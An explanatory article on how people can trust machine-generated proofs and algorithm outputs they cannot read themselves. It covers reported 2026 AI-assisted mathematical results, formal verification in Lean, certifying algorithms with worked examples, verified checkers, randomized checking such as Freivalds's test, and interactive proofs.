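# Using and verifying machine-generated proofs and algorithms that humans cannot check

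## Results nobody can check and what it means to use them

A mathematical proof derives a statement from accepted assumptions by steps that allow no exceptions. An algorithm is a procedure that turns an input into an answer by definite steps, such as the method a navigation program uses to find a route. People have mostly trusted both because somebody could follow them. A referee read the proof before a journal printed it, and a programmer could explain why the procedure worked. A proof is called surveyable if a competent person can read and follow it from start to finish. Since the 1970s computers have helped to produce proofs that are not surveyable, and in 2026 artificial intelligence (AI) systems produced many more. Anyone who wants to use such a result has to know what to check and how to check it.

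### Two results of 2026

That year, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced two results he had found with the company's Claude models. One took other people minutes to confirm, but nobody has read the other.

The quick one concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in its general form in 1939. It is about maps that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible nearby. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed by another polynomial map. The eminent mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner were among those who claimed proofs, but every one of these proofs contained a subtle error,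 according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

In July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample on the social network X. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The check has two parts. The first is to expand the determinant, which gives −2 at every point. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, describes this as a tedious but simple calculus exercise. The second is to substitute two points into the map. The point (0, 0, −1/4) immediately gives (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2; the first coordinate is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0. Two different points have the same image, so the map has no inverse and the conjecture is false in three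 dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, since the map can leave the extra coordinates unchanged. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed all this with separate software in an entry dated 20 July. The two-dimensional case remains open.

Finding the map was harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao counted roughly 1,300 coefficients that all have to cancel for the determinant to be constant, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The map could be checked without knowing why the cancellation happens. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates David Speyer's geometric explanation to 23 July,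 several days after the conjecture was disproved.

The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to its predicted value. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof without a paper to explain it. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. In an accompanying note, Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and he put the length of a prose version at more than 250,000 pages. He later called that number a joke. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives about 60,000. The next day, after several checking programs had accepted the proof, the maintainers of Lean and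 its main library declared full confidence in it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians may yet come to understand the proof. By 22 November Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft guide to its methods, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported.

### Length, difficulty and number

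People fail to check results for several reasons, which are easy to confuse. One is length. Someone who read one line of the Riemann proof every minute, eight hours a day, every day, would finish in about 97 years. The individual steps can still be easy. In a prose version that Claude wrote and Alpöge looked at, Theorem 1 begins with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2.

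The length of a Lean file is a poor guide to whether people can follow the argument behind it, though. In September 2026 Claude translated a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The translation ran to 13 million lines, according to The Indian Express, but mathematicians had been reading Wiles's argument for three decades. The Riemann proof may also contain something a person could follow. Alpöge expects short arguments to appear fairly soon, but he had not had time to look for them.

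A proof can also be too difficult to check, even when its length is manageable. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, asked specialists in computer-checked mathematics to examine one of his proofs because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, they had confirmed it half a year later. Anthropic notes that understanding a new result deeply enough to be confident in it can take months or years, even for people already in the field.

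Even short, fairly easy results can also go unchecked if there are too many for the available readers. On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, sorted into 372 families. Of the 719 that remained after early withdrawals, OpenAI listed 300 as having their main result in Lean. The main results of the other 419 are supported only by prose. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that she objected to such releases because they call for unpaid labour from researchers on texts that may not have been meant for human readers. The flow of results is unlikely to slow. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Tao expects mathematicians to attack thousands of problems at a time and study the outcomes statistically.

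These problems are worth separating because they have different remedies. Once a proof is written in a language a computer can check, its length affects only the computing bill, and it no longer matters how few people know the field. The number of results is a harder problem, because somebody still has to spend time reading each formal statement and deciding whether it matches the claim made in prose.

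### Two proofs that defeated their referees

None of this began with AI. The four colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, announced a proof in 1976. They drew up a list of nearly two thousand small arrangements of regions and argued that every map must contain at least one of them. A computer then confirmed, for each arrangement, that a smallest map needing five colours could not contain it. So no smallest such map exists, and therefore none exists at all. The computer's share took over a thousand hours, which no referee could repeat by hand, and the human share included hundreds of pages of diagrams. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas set out to read the proof, soon gave up, and constructed a simpler one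 of their own, which also needed a computer. (Philosophers meanwhile argued over whether Appel and Haken had given a proof at all.)

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculation. After years of work, a panel of referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all of it. Ordinary refereeing could not settle the matter, so Hales set out to have a computer check the proof. By his own later estimate in The Indian Express, that took about 20 person-years and some 500,000 lines of proof scripts. Claude's translation of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. The comparison is loose, since the two proofs and the two systems differ, but it largely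 explains why computer checking, once suited only to a few famous theorems, now looks routine.

### What a machine check consists of

Hales needed a proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks definitions, statements and proofs that people or AI systems write in a formal language. Lean is a widely used proof assistant, and a community of reviewers maintains Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics. Formalisation means translating a statement or proof from ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language.

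Inside a proof assistant, a small part called the kernel decides whether a formal proof is valid. It tests each step against a fixed list of logical rules and ignores everything else, including how the proof was found. The kernel is one example of a checker, a program that accepts or rejects a proof or other evidence without having to find it. A kernel has little in common with Claude. It applies its rules literally, whereas Claude is statistical and can be wrong in unpredictable ways. This makes using one to check the other less circular than it sounds, a concern acknowledged in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

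Some answers can be checked without a full formal proof because they come with a certificate, which is data that lets a simple program confirm the answer. Alpöge's formulas, together with two points that they map to the same point, are a certificate that the Jacobian conjecture is false, and any algebra package can check this certificate.

Checking a program also requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do, such as "given a road map and two junctions, return a route between them that no other route beats". A check against the wrong specification can succeed and still be worthless, so the specification belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a check to be reliable. For the Jacobian map, the trusted base is some school algebra. For the Riemann proof, it includes a kernel, the computer that runs it, and the formal statement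 of the hypothesis, which is a good deal more to trust but still far less than 17 million lines.

### Running an algorithm, or relying on a theorem

Running an algorithm and acting on its answers carries different risks from taking a theorem as a premise and reasoning from it.

People can often use an algorithm without understanding it, or even without a proof that it works. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov proposed a faster version of gradient descent, the standard method of looking for a function's lowest point by repeatedly stepping downhill. For 42 years nobody could prove that his version always settles down instead of swinging back and forth around the bottom forever. Engineers used it anyway, because they could see where each run ended up. Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a proof in October 2025 with the help of ChatGPT, according to Quanta Magazine. A commenter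 on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) similarly wrote that an automatic procedure for finding antiderivatives gives no insight but is exactly what people need if they just want to compute.

Someone who uses a result as a premise has nothing comparable to look at. If the premise is false, the conclusions that rest on it may look sound until somebody finds the error. On 7 October 2026, one day after its large release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error, and the other two used a construction that the error invalidated. Anybody who had built an argument on the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions before July was in the same position. The two uses often mix, because an algorithm's guarantee may depend on a theorem. Its user can test individual answers, but the guarantee for future answers depends on the theorem being true.

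### Four claims about one algorithm

"The algorithm works" can mean at least four things: this answer is right, every answer will be right, the algorithm finishes within a stated time, or no better algorithm exists. The problem of finding the shortest route through a road network shows how much these claims differ.

Four junctions, S, A, B and T, are joined by two-way roads with these travel times in minutes: S–A 4, S–B 1, A–B 2, A–T 3, B–T 7. A program proposes S–B–A–T, which takes 6 minutes, as the fastest route from S to T. To check this, we can label S with 0, B with 1, A with 3 and T with 6, then use five subtractions to confirm that the labels at the two ends of each road differ by no more than its travel time. Travelling a road therefore never raises the label by more than the minutes spent on it, so every route from S to T takes at least 6 minutes and none is faster than the one proposed.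 The check works whether the route came from a textbook method, an AI system or a lucky guess, and on a map of a continent it still needs only one subtraction per road. The labels are called a certificate, and an algorithm that supplies a certificate with every answer is called a certifying algorithm.

Checking individual routes cannot show that a method will always be right, because there are infinitely many possible networks. That requires a proof. The method Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959 works outward from the start and repeatedly settles the nearest junction it has not yet settled. The proof is that any other route to that junction would first have to pass through some other unsettled junction at least as far away, and the remaining roads could not shorten the trip. The last step assumes that no road has negative length. This is true when length is measured in minutes, but it can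 be false when length is the energy used by an electric car, which recovers charge when it goes downhill. Dijkstra's method can then return a wrong route. A million trial runs on flat cities would never reveal this, but the numbering test, applied in the direction of travel, would still catch each wrong route as it appeared.

An algorithm can also give only correct answers and still take too long for the driver. A clock can time a single run, but a guarantee about all runs requires a proof that counts steps in the worst case. The simplest form of Dijkstra's method scans every junction each time it settles one, so n junctions take about n² steps. For a million junctions that is a trillion steps, or about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. A better way of keeping track of the nearest junction reduces this to tens of millions of steps on a typical road map, which take a fraction of a second.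 Such figures are only rough, because theorists usually prove the asymptotic running time, which is how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, ignoring constant factors. The actual time has to be measured. Formal proofs about running time may also take longer to appear than formal proofs of correctness. Another commenter on Computational Complexity, who had formalised a universal Turing machine (a standard theoretical model of a computer), advised others not to try it because it was too painful.

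The claim that no better algorithm exists covers every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of, so a certificate for one route or a proof about Dijkstra's method cannot establish it. It is easy to show that any correct algorithm must, in the worst case, look at every road, since a road it skipped might have been the shortcut. But there is a gap between that minimum and the best known method, and a long failure to find a better algorithm does not prove that none exists. For about four decades, the best version of Dijkstra's method was the fastest known for networks with few roads per junction, until Ran Duan and colleagues published an asymptotically faster algorithm in 2025. Drivers lost nothing by relying on the older method in the meantime. The claim matters to researchers deciding whether to keep looking, and to anyone whose encrypted messages stay private only as long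 as no fast way to break the code exists.

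## Algorithms that prove each answer correct

The labels on the four-junction map let a driver rely on a route without knowing anything about the program that found it. The same approach works for many other problems. Where it works, it is probably the safest way to use an algorithm that nobody understands, because the user never has to trust the algorithm.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes the general scheme. The user supplies an input x, and the algorithm returns an output y and a certificate, or witness, w. A checker reads all three and accepts only if w proves that y is a correct output for x. In the road map example, x is the map with its two chosen junctions, y is the route and w is the set of labels.

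A certificate must be easy to check, and there must also be a short argument that the answer is correct whenever its certificate passes. A complete log of the program's run fails the second requirement. A checker could confirm that the log records a genuine run, but the answer would be guaranteed correct only if the program were correct, which the user doesn't know. Adding a formal proof of the program's correctness to the log would provide that guarantee. McConnell and colleagues use this construction to show that any deterministic program with such a proof has a certifying version that is slower by at most a constant factor. They don't recommend it in practice, since people mostly want certificates when no such proof is available.

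The user does not need to know why a certificate exists for every input, or how the algorithm finds one. Computing the greatest common divisor is a very old example. Suppose a program outputs 18 as the largest number dividing both 252 and 198, along with the equation 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. The user can check that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any other common divisor also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger. The extended version of Euclid's algorithm finds the multipliers 4 and −5, but the user can check them without knowing that algorithm.

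### Reasons for a yes and reasons for a no

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines between them, called edges. An algorithm can test whether two colours are enough to colour a graph's vertices so that every edge has differently coloured ends. The certificate is the colouring if the answer is yes, and a cycle with an odd number of edges if it is no. Colours have to alternate along a cycle, so after an odd number of steps the starting vertex would need both colours.

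The usual algorithm needs only a small change to produce these certificates. It colours one vertex red, its neighbours green, their uncoloured neighbours red and so on, and it records which vertex gave each one its colour. If both ends of an edge get the same colour, the program follows the records back from each end until the two trails meet. The trails and the edge form an odd cycle.

A harder question is whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any edges crossing. This question led Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher to certificates. They were developing LEDA, a widely used library of programs for graphs and geometry, which gained a planarity test in 1991. The test followed a published algorithm known to be correct, and its developers had tried it on a small number of graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a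 drawing of it that had no crossings. They took some days to find the bug. McConnell and colleagues blame the programming error, but also users' willingness to accept a "no" without proof because the underlying algorithm had a good reputation.

Mehlhorn and Näher decided that a program should justify its answers in a way its user can easily check. For a planar graph, their software library LEDA lists the edges around each vertex in order, which describes a drawing without giving exact positions. The checker uses these lists to count the regions into which the drawing would divide the plane. For a connected graph, it accepts if the number of vertices plus the number of regions equals the number of edges plus 2, a relation Leonhard Euler discovered.

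For a non-planar graph, the program identifies one of two patterns inside it, called Kuratowski subgraphs. One has five vertices, each connected to all the others. The other has two groups of three vertices, with each vertex connected to every vertex in the other group. The connections may run through additional vertices. A short calculation shows that the five-vertex pattern can't be drawn without crossings. It has 10 connections, so by Euler's relation such a drawing would have 7 regions. But each region has at least three connections on its border, and each connection borders at most two regions, so there can be at most 20/3 regions, which means at most 6. Kuratowski's theorem that every non-planar graph contains one of the two patterns is much harder to prove, but the user doesn't need it to check the answer.

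In his slides *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn claims that he and Näher were the first, in 1995, to make certifying algorithms the design principle of a large library, though he does not claim to have invented the idea.

### A maximum matching on five vertices

Finding a maximum matching in a graph is a better test of the approach, because the algorithm is difficult even for specialists. A matching is a set of edges that have no vertices in common, and a maximum matching has as many edges as possible. If the vertices are people and the edges connect those willing to work together, the task is to form as many pairs as possible. Jack Edmonds published the first efficient algorithm for this in 1965, and it already produced a certificate.

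Five people, A, B, C, D and E, sit in a ring and will work only with their neighbours. In the graph of possible pairs, each person is a vertex and the edges are AB, BC, CD, DE and EA. An algorithm proposes the pairs AB and CD, which leaves E alone. To show that no other choice gives three pairs, it also labels every vertex with a whole number. Each edge must either touch a vertex labelled 1 or connect two vertices with the same label, which must be at least 2.

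Write n₁ for the number of vertices labelled 1, n₂ for the number labelled 2, and so on. Any labelling that obeys the rule limits the size of every matching M in the graph:

|M| ≤ n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

Here |M| is the number of edges in M, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Edges in a matching never share a vertex, so at most n₁ edges of M touch a vertex labelled 1. By the rule, every other edge of M connects two vertices with the same label i, where i is at least 2. Each such edge uses two of the nᵢ vertices with that label, so there are at most ⌊nᵢ/2⌋ of them for each i. Adding these limits proves the bound.

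In the ring, the algorithm labels all five vertices 2. Every edge connects two vertices labelled 2, so the labelling obeys the rule. Since n₁ = 0 and n₂ = 5, no matching has more than ⌊5/2⌋ = 2 edges. The proposed matching has 2 edges, so it is as large as possible.

The check that shows five people cannot form three pairs also works on a graph with a million vertices, where the answer is not obvious without a certificate. The label 1 is useful when many people depend on the same partner. If four people will work only with a fifth, labelling the fifth person 1 and the others 0 shows that only one pair is possible. Edmonds also proved that every maximum matching has a labelling that meets the bound. That proof is the difficult part, and again the user can ignore it. In LEDA, the program that finds the matching has 280 lines and its checker has 26.

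### Flows, prices and other bounds

The labelling works because it gives a limit that is easy to prove, and the proposed answer reaches that limit. Many other certificates have this form. Suppose a network of pipes carries water from a source to a town, and a program gives 50 litres a second as the most the network can deliver. Its certificate divides the junctions into two groups, with the source in one and the town in the other, such that the pipes leading from the source's group to the town's have a total capacity of 50 litres a second. All the water must pass through those pipes, so no plan can deliver more. Such a division is called a cut, and in every network the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut.

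Linear programming generalises this to a large family of planning problems. Suppose a workshop earns 30 euros from each table and 20 from each chair. A table takes 2 units of wood and 1 hour, a chair takes 1 unit of wood and 1 hour, and the workshop has 100 units of wood and 80 hours. A solver returns a plan of 20 tables and 60 chairs, which uses all the wood and hours and earns 1,800 euros. Its certificate is a pair of prices, 10 euros for a unit of wood and 10 for an hour. At those prices, the wood and time in a table are worth 30 euros and those in a chair 20, exactly what each earns. All the wood and hours together are worth 100 × 10 + 80 × 10 = 1,800 euros, so no plan can earn more.

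In matrix notation, the problem is to maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0. The certificate is a list of prices y ≥ 0 with yᵀA ≥ cᵀ. Every permitted plan x then satisfies

cᵀx ≤ yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb,

so a plan whose earnings equal yᵀb is optimal. The theorem that suitable prices exist whenever there is an optimal plan is called strong duality.

Real solvers round their numbers, so the two totals may not match exactly. McConnell and colleagues cite problems on which popular solvers such as CPLEX fail. The usual remedy is to take from the solver only its choice of which limits are binding and which products to make. The checker then uses that choice to recompute the plan and the prices in exact fractions, and tests both. This keeps the solver's speed while preventing its rounding errors from causing the checker to accept a wrong plan.

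Researchers are still finding certificates for programs that people previously had to trust. Drecun (2026), in *An algorithmic construction of Nullstellensatz certificates for graph automorphism groups*, constructs them for programs that find all the symmetries of a graph. It is easy to test each symmetry on a list, but much harder to show that the list generates every symmetry. Drecun reduces the harder task to showing that a system of polynomial equations has no solution. A certificate can show this by combining the equations into a contradiction. The program and its verifier handle graphs with hundreds of vertices, so the method works but is still limited in scale.

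### Verified checkers

The user now has to trust the checker instead of the algorithm. When people asked Mehlhorn how he knew the checkers were right, he used to answer that they were simple programs. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, including Mehlhorn, found in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) that this was not good enough. LEDA's matching checker never tested whether the proposed pairs were edges of the graph. In the ring of five, it could have accepted the pairs AC and BD, although neither pair are neighbours, because the pairs share no vertex and there are two of them, as the labels allow.

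Alkassar and colleagues wrote checkers for graph connectivity, shortest paths and maximum matching. They used VCC, a tool for verifying C programs, to prove that each checker always stops and accepts exactly the valid certificates. They then used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that any answer with a valid certificate is correct. Their matching checker has 124 lines of C, and verifying it took another 823 lines of annotations, definitions and proofs. The hardest part was showing that a running total could never become too large for the computer's number format, rather than the mathematics of matchings. Building the framework and completing a first example took several months, but the tools can recheck all three proofs in about a minute.

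Shortest paths show why even a short argument for a certificate deserves a formal proof. Suppose a program returns a table of distances from S without giving the routes. A natural test can accept a wrong table. It checks that no junction's distance exceeds the distance to a neighbor plus the length of the road from that neighbor, and that every junction except S has an incoming road that exactly accounts for its distance. Suppose the road from S to U takes one minute, and the roads between U and V take no time in either direction. A table with 0 for every junction passes because U and V account for each other's distances, yet U is a minute from S. The verified checker prevents this by also requiring the number of roads on a route from S to each junction, which must rise by one along each road used to account for a distance.

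The team verified C programs but not the original C++ code in LEDA. They also did not verify the algorithms that produce the answers. Users of the verified checkers do not have to trust those algorithms, but they still have to trust the verification tools, the compiler and the hardware.

### What an accepted answer leaves open

As in the road map example, a certificate proves only one answer correct. This may not matter to someone planning deliveries, since the checker will examine the next answer too. Certificates also make testing much more powerful, because developers can test the program on inputs whose right answers nobody knows.

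Running time still needs its own proof. *Verified Textbook Algorithms. A Biased Survey* (Nipkow, Eberl and Haslbeck, 2020) covers such proofs alongside proofs of correctness. Producing certificates can also slow an algorithm down. According to McConnell and colleagues, certification makes planarity testing between 2 and 10 times slower. For testing whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two vertices, the best certifying method they knew took time proportional to the square of the number of vertices, while ordinary methods took time proportional to the size of the graph.

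Certificates may also depend on assumptions about the input. A program that looks up a name in an alphabetical list can prove that the name is absent by pointing to the two neighbouring entries it would fall between. This is a proof only if the list is in order, and checking that would take far longer than the search. The checker also needs its own copy of the input, or some other protection against changes to it. Otherwise, a sorting program could return an ordered list of the wrong items undetected.

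*Semi-Streaming Algorithms for Graph Property Certification* (2025) considers a user who sees the edges of a huge graph one at a time, cannot store them all, and gets a certificate from a cloud service. For various graph problems, it establishes how much memory the user needs to check the certificate and how long the certificate must be.

### Answers without short certificates

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a map and returns to its start. A tour's length is easy to check, but nobody knows of a kind of certificate that proves no shorter tour exists and is always short and quick to check. There is a theoretical reason to doubt that such certificates exist. If they did, the "no" answers to a vast range of other problems would also have them, though only the "yes" answers to those problems are known to. The classes NP and coNP would then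 be equal, and most specialists expect that they are not.

In practice people can often prove a tour optimal anyway, but the certificate is longer. McConnell and colleagues give an example with six cities and nine roads in which the shortest tour has length 10. A linear program that allows a tour to use half a road gives a lower bound of only 9. The proof then splits into two cases: tours that use a particular road and tours that avoid it. The linear program gives a bound of 10 in each case, so the tour of length 10 is optimal. Larger maps may need many rounds of splitting, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. Satisfiability solvers, which are programs that solve logical formulas, keep logs that can grow in a similar way. David Applegate and colleagues nevertheless certified that a tour of 85,900 cities was optimal, after it had been found by a heuristic, a method without any guarantee.

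A problem's general difficulty does not determine how hard a particular case will be. *frb100-40 After Two Decades* (2026) examines a test graph with 4,000 vertices, where the task is to find the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. For this problem, too, short certificates are not known to exist for every graph. But this graph's vertices fall into 100 groups of 40, and every vertex is connected to all the others in its group. A valid set can therefore contain at most one vertex from each group, or 100 in all. The certificate lists 100 vertices, and checking all 572,774 edges shows that none connects two of them.

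An incomplete proof may also be enough. If the six-city calculation had stopped at a lower bound of 9, it would still have shown that the tour of cost 10 was at most about 11% more expensive than the best one, which might be close enough for a delivery company.

### When the check fails

When the checker rejects an output, the user cannot tell whether the answer or the certificate is wrong. In the ring of five, the program might propose the correct pairs AB and CD but label A, C and D with 1 and the others with 0. Those labels obey the rule, but they prove only that at most three pairs are possible, so the checker rejects a correct answer. The user has to discard it or find another certificate.

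Programs usually run the fast algorithm first and, if its answer fails the check, switch to a slower, better understood algorithm called a fallback. The fallback's answers should either go through the same checker or be justified by a separate proof. The fast algorithm also needs a time limit, because it might never return an answer to check. A rejected answer is sometimes still useful. In linear programming, an exact method can start from a solver's nearly optimal answer and may then need little further computation. If the fast algorithm makes random choices, running it again may produce an answer that passes.

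Suppose the fast algorithm takes 1 second, the check takes 0.1 seconds and the fallback takes 100 seconds. If one answer in a hundred fails the check, the average time is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.1 seconds. This is faster on average than always using the fallback unless almost 99% of the answers fail. So even a rather unreliable algorithm can be worth using if checking is fast and someone is willing to maintain both programs.

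The worst case is 101.1 seconds, slightly longer than using the fallback alone. Failures may also come in clusters, because the inputs on which an algorithm fails are often similar, and an attacker who discovers such inputs could send only those. A system that has to respond within ten seconds therefore cannot rely on the average time. It needs a fallback that always finishes in time, even if its answer is acceptable but not the best.

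## Checking computations with random tests and questions

A valid certificate leaves no doubt about an answer. A user who can accept a tiny chance of error can check many more computations, including some for which nobody knows a short certificate. The checker uses random numbers to test the answer, which can take far less work than repeating the computation. The user knows the largest possible chance of error in advance and can reduce it by running more tests.

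### Freivalds's test for matrix products

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry of the product AB comes from multiplying a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and adding the results. Computing the whole product this way takes about n³ steps when both matrices have n rows and n columns, though faster methods exist. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test a claimed product C without computing AB. The test takes about n² steps, only a few times longer than reading the matrices.

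The checker tosses a coin n times and writes the results as a column r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, and compares A(Br) with Cr. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² steps, so A(Br) is quick to compute. Computing (AB)r instead would require first computing AB, which the checker is trying to avoid. If C is right, the two columns are always equal.

A small case shows what happens if C is wrong. Semicolons separate the rows:

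A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 51)

The last entry of C should be 50. If r is (0, 1), then Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so the checker rejects C. It also rejects C if r is (1, 1), because A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94). If r is (1, 0) or (0, 0), the wrong entry is multiplied by 0 and C passes. The four values of r are equally likely, so the chance of missing the error is exactly 1/2.

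The chance that the checker accepts a wrong C is at most 1/2, whatever the matrices. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The checker accepts only if every entry of Dr is 0. Entry i of Dr equals d times the jth coin toss, plus a sum that depends only on the other tosses. Whatever the other tosses are, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes this entry by d, so the entry cannot be 0 for both values. The checker therefore rejects C for at least one of the two equally likely outcomes of the jth toss.

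If each round uses new coin tosses, a wrong product passes k rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. For n = 10,000, the school method takes about a trillion multiplications, while twenty rounds of the test take about 6 billion steps and miss an error less than once in a million. The checker can also do all arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime p and draw the entries of r from all p possible remainders. One round then misses an error with probability at most 1/p.

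Ordinary software testing gives no such bound, since a program may fail only on inputs that nobody tried. Freivalds's bound holds for every wrong C, even one designed to deceive the checker, because the probability comes from the checker's random choice of r. The only condition is that nobody can predict r before fixing C. Someone who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C without the check detecting it.

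The test saves time only if computing the answer takes much longer than reading the input. *Maverick* (2026), which concerns language-model calculations that users run on someone else's computer, points out that the test saves no time when a matrix is multiplied by a single column, because the calculation and the test both take about n² steps.

### Checking a program against its own answers

Freivalds's test uses a special property of matrices. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) proposed a more general method, in which a program checker runs the suspect program on further inputs and looks for inconsistencies. If the program is right on every input, the checker must accept. If the program's answer to the user's question is wrong, the checker must report a fault with high probability. If that answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker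 may either accept or report a fault.

Their example is graph isomorphism. Two graphs G and H are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of G can turn it into H. Suppose the program reports that they are. The checker marks one vertex of G, then marks each vertex of H in turn and reruns the program until it reports that the marked graphs are isomorphic. The checker keeps those marks and moves on to the next vertex of G. Once it has matched every vertex of G with one of H, it compares the edges directly. If the matching fails, the program has made a mistake.

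A "no" is harder to check because nobody knows a general short certificate for it (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*). The checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the chosen graph's labels at random, and runs the program to test whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to G. If the original "no" was right, a correct program always answers yes for a shuffled G and no for a shuffled H. If G and H are isomorphic, a shuffled G looks exactly like a shuffled H, so the program can only guess which one it has received, and it guesses wrong half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance that the checker misses the error is less than one in a million.

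*Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) shows ways to recover right answers from programs that are right on most inputs. Suppose a program should multiply a number by 37 and return the remainder after division by 101, but it is wrong only for the input 5. To find the answer for 5, we pick a random number, say 20, and run the program on 20 and on 20 + 5 = 25. It returns 33 and 16. Since 37 × 25 − 37 × 20 = 37 × 5, the answer is 16 − 33 = −17, or 84 after adding 101. The method fails only if the random number is 0 or 5, because one of the two runs then uses the faulty input.

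If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, one attempt is right at least 98% of the time, and a majority vote over several attempts makes errors very rare. The user also has to establish that the program is right on most inputs. One test is to pick random numbers x and y and compare the program's answer for x + y with the sum of its answers for x and y. If the program nearly always passes, it multiplies almost every input by the same number, but a further test has to confirm that this number is 37. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how to make both the testing and the correction as reliable as the user wants.

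Self-correction also works for matrix products. With random matrices R and S,

AB = (A − R)(B − S) + (A − R)S + R(B − S) + RS.

In arithmetic modulo a prime, each of the four products has completely random inputs. A multiplication program that fails on 1% of inputs therefore gets all four right at least 96% of the time, and Freivalds's test can check the total. This method could replace a slow fallback algorithm. But it requires a way to work out one answer from the answers to random questions, and for many problems nobody knows how to do that.

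### Interactive proofs and the sum-check protocol

In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a prover with much more. The prover, which might be a company that ran a long calculation, could be lying. Completeness requires that an honest prover can convince the checker of any true claim with high probability. Soundness requires that any prover, however powerful, has only a small probability of convincing the checker of a false claim. The shuffled-graph test has both properties as long as the prover cannot see the coin.

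Interactive proofs are especially useful for counting. For example, if each variable in the formula "(x or y) and z" is either true or false, three of the eight possible assignments make the formula true. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, and a list of the ones that work could be far too long to read. No known kind of certificate for these counts is always short. Such a certificate could also prove that a formula has no solution, so we have the same reason to doubt that one exists as we do for the travelling-salesman problem.

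The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund and colleagues devised around 1990, lets a prover demonstrate the count by answering questions. The first step is to turn the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The example becomes

g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)z,

which is 1 for each assignment that makes the formula true and 0 for the others. Adding g over all eight assignments therefore gives the count. The expression also has values at numbers such as 5, which have no logical meaning but are useful for testing. The arithmetic again uses remainders modulo a prime, here 101, which has to be larger than any possible count.

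The prover claims that the total is 3. It sends an expression in x alone, which should equal the sum of g(x, y, z) over the four choices of y and z. The correct expression is x + 1. The checker substitutes 0 and 1 for x, adds the results, and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed. It then picks a random number, say 5, and fixes x at that value. If the expression is correct, the sum of g(5, y, z) over the choices of y and z must be 5 + 1 = 6. The checker now has a claim about two variables instead of three.

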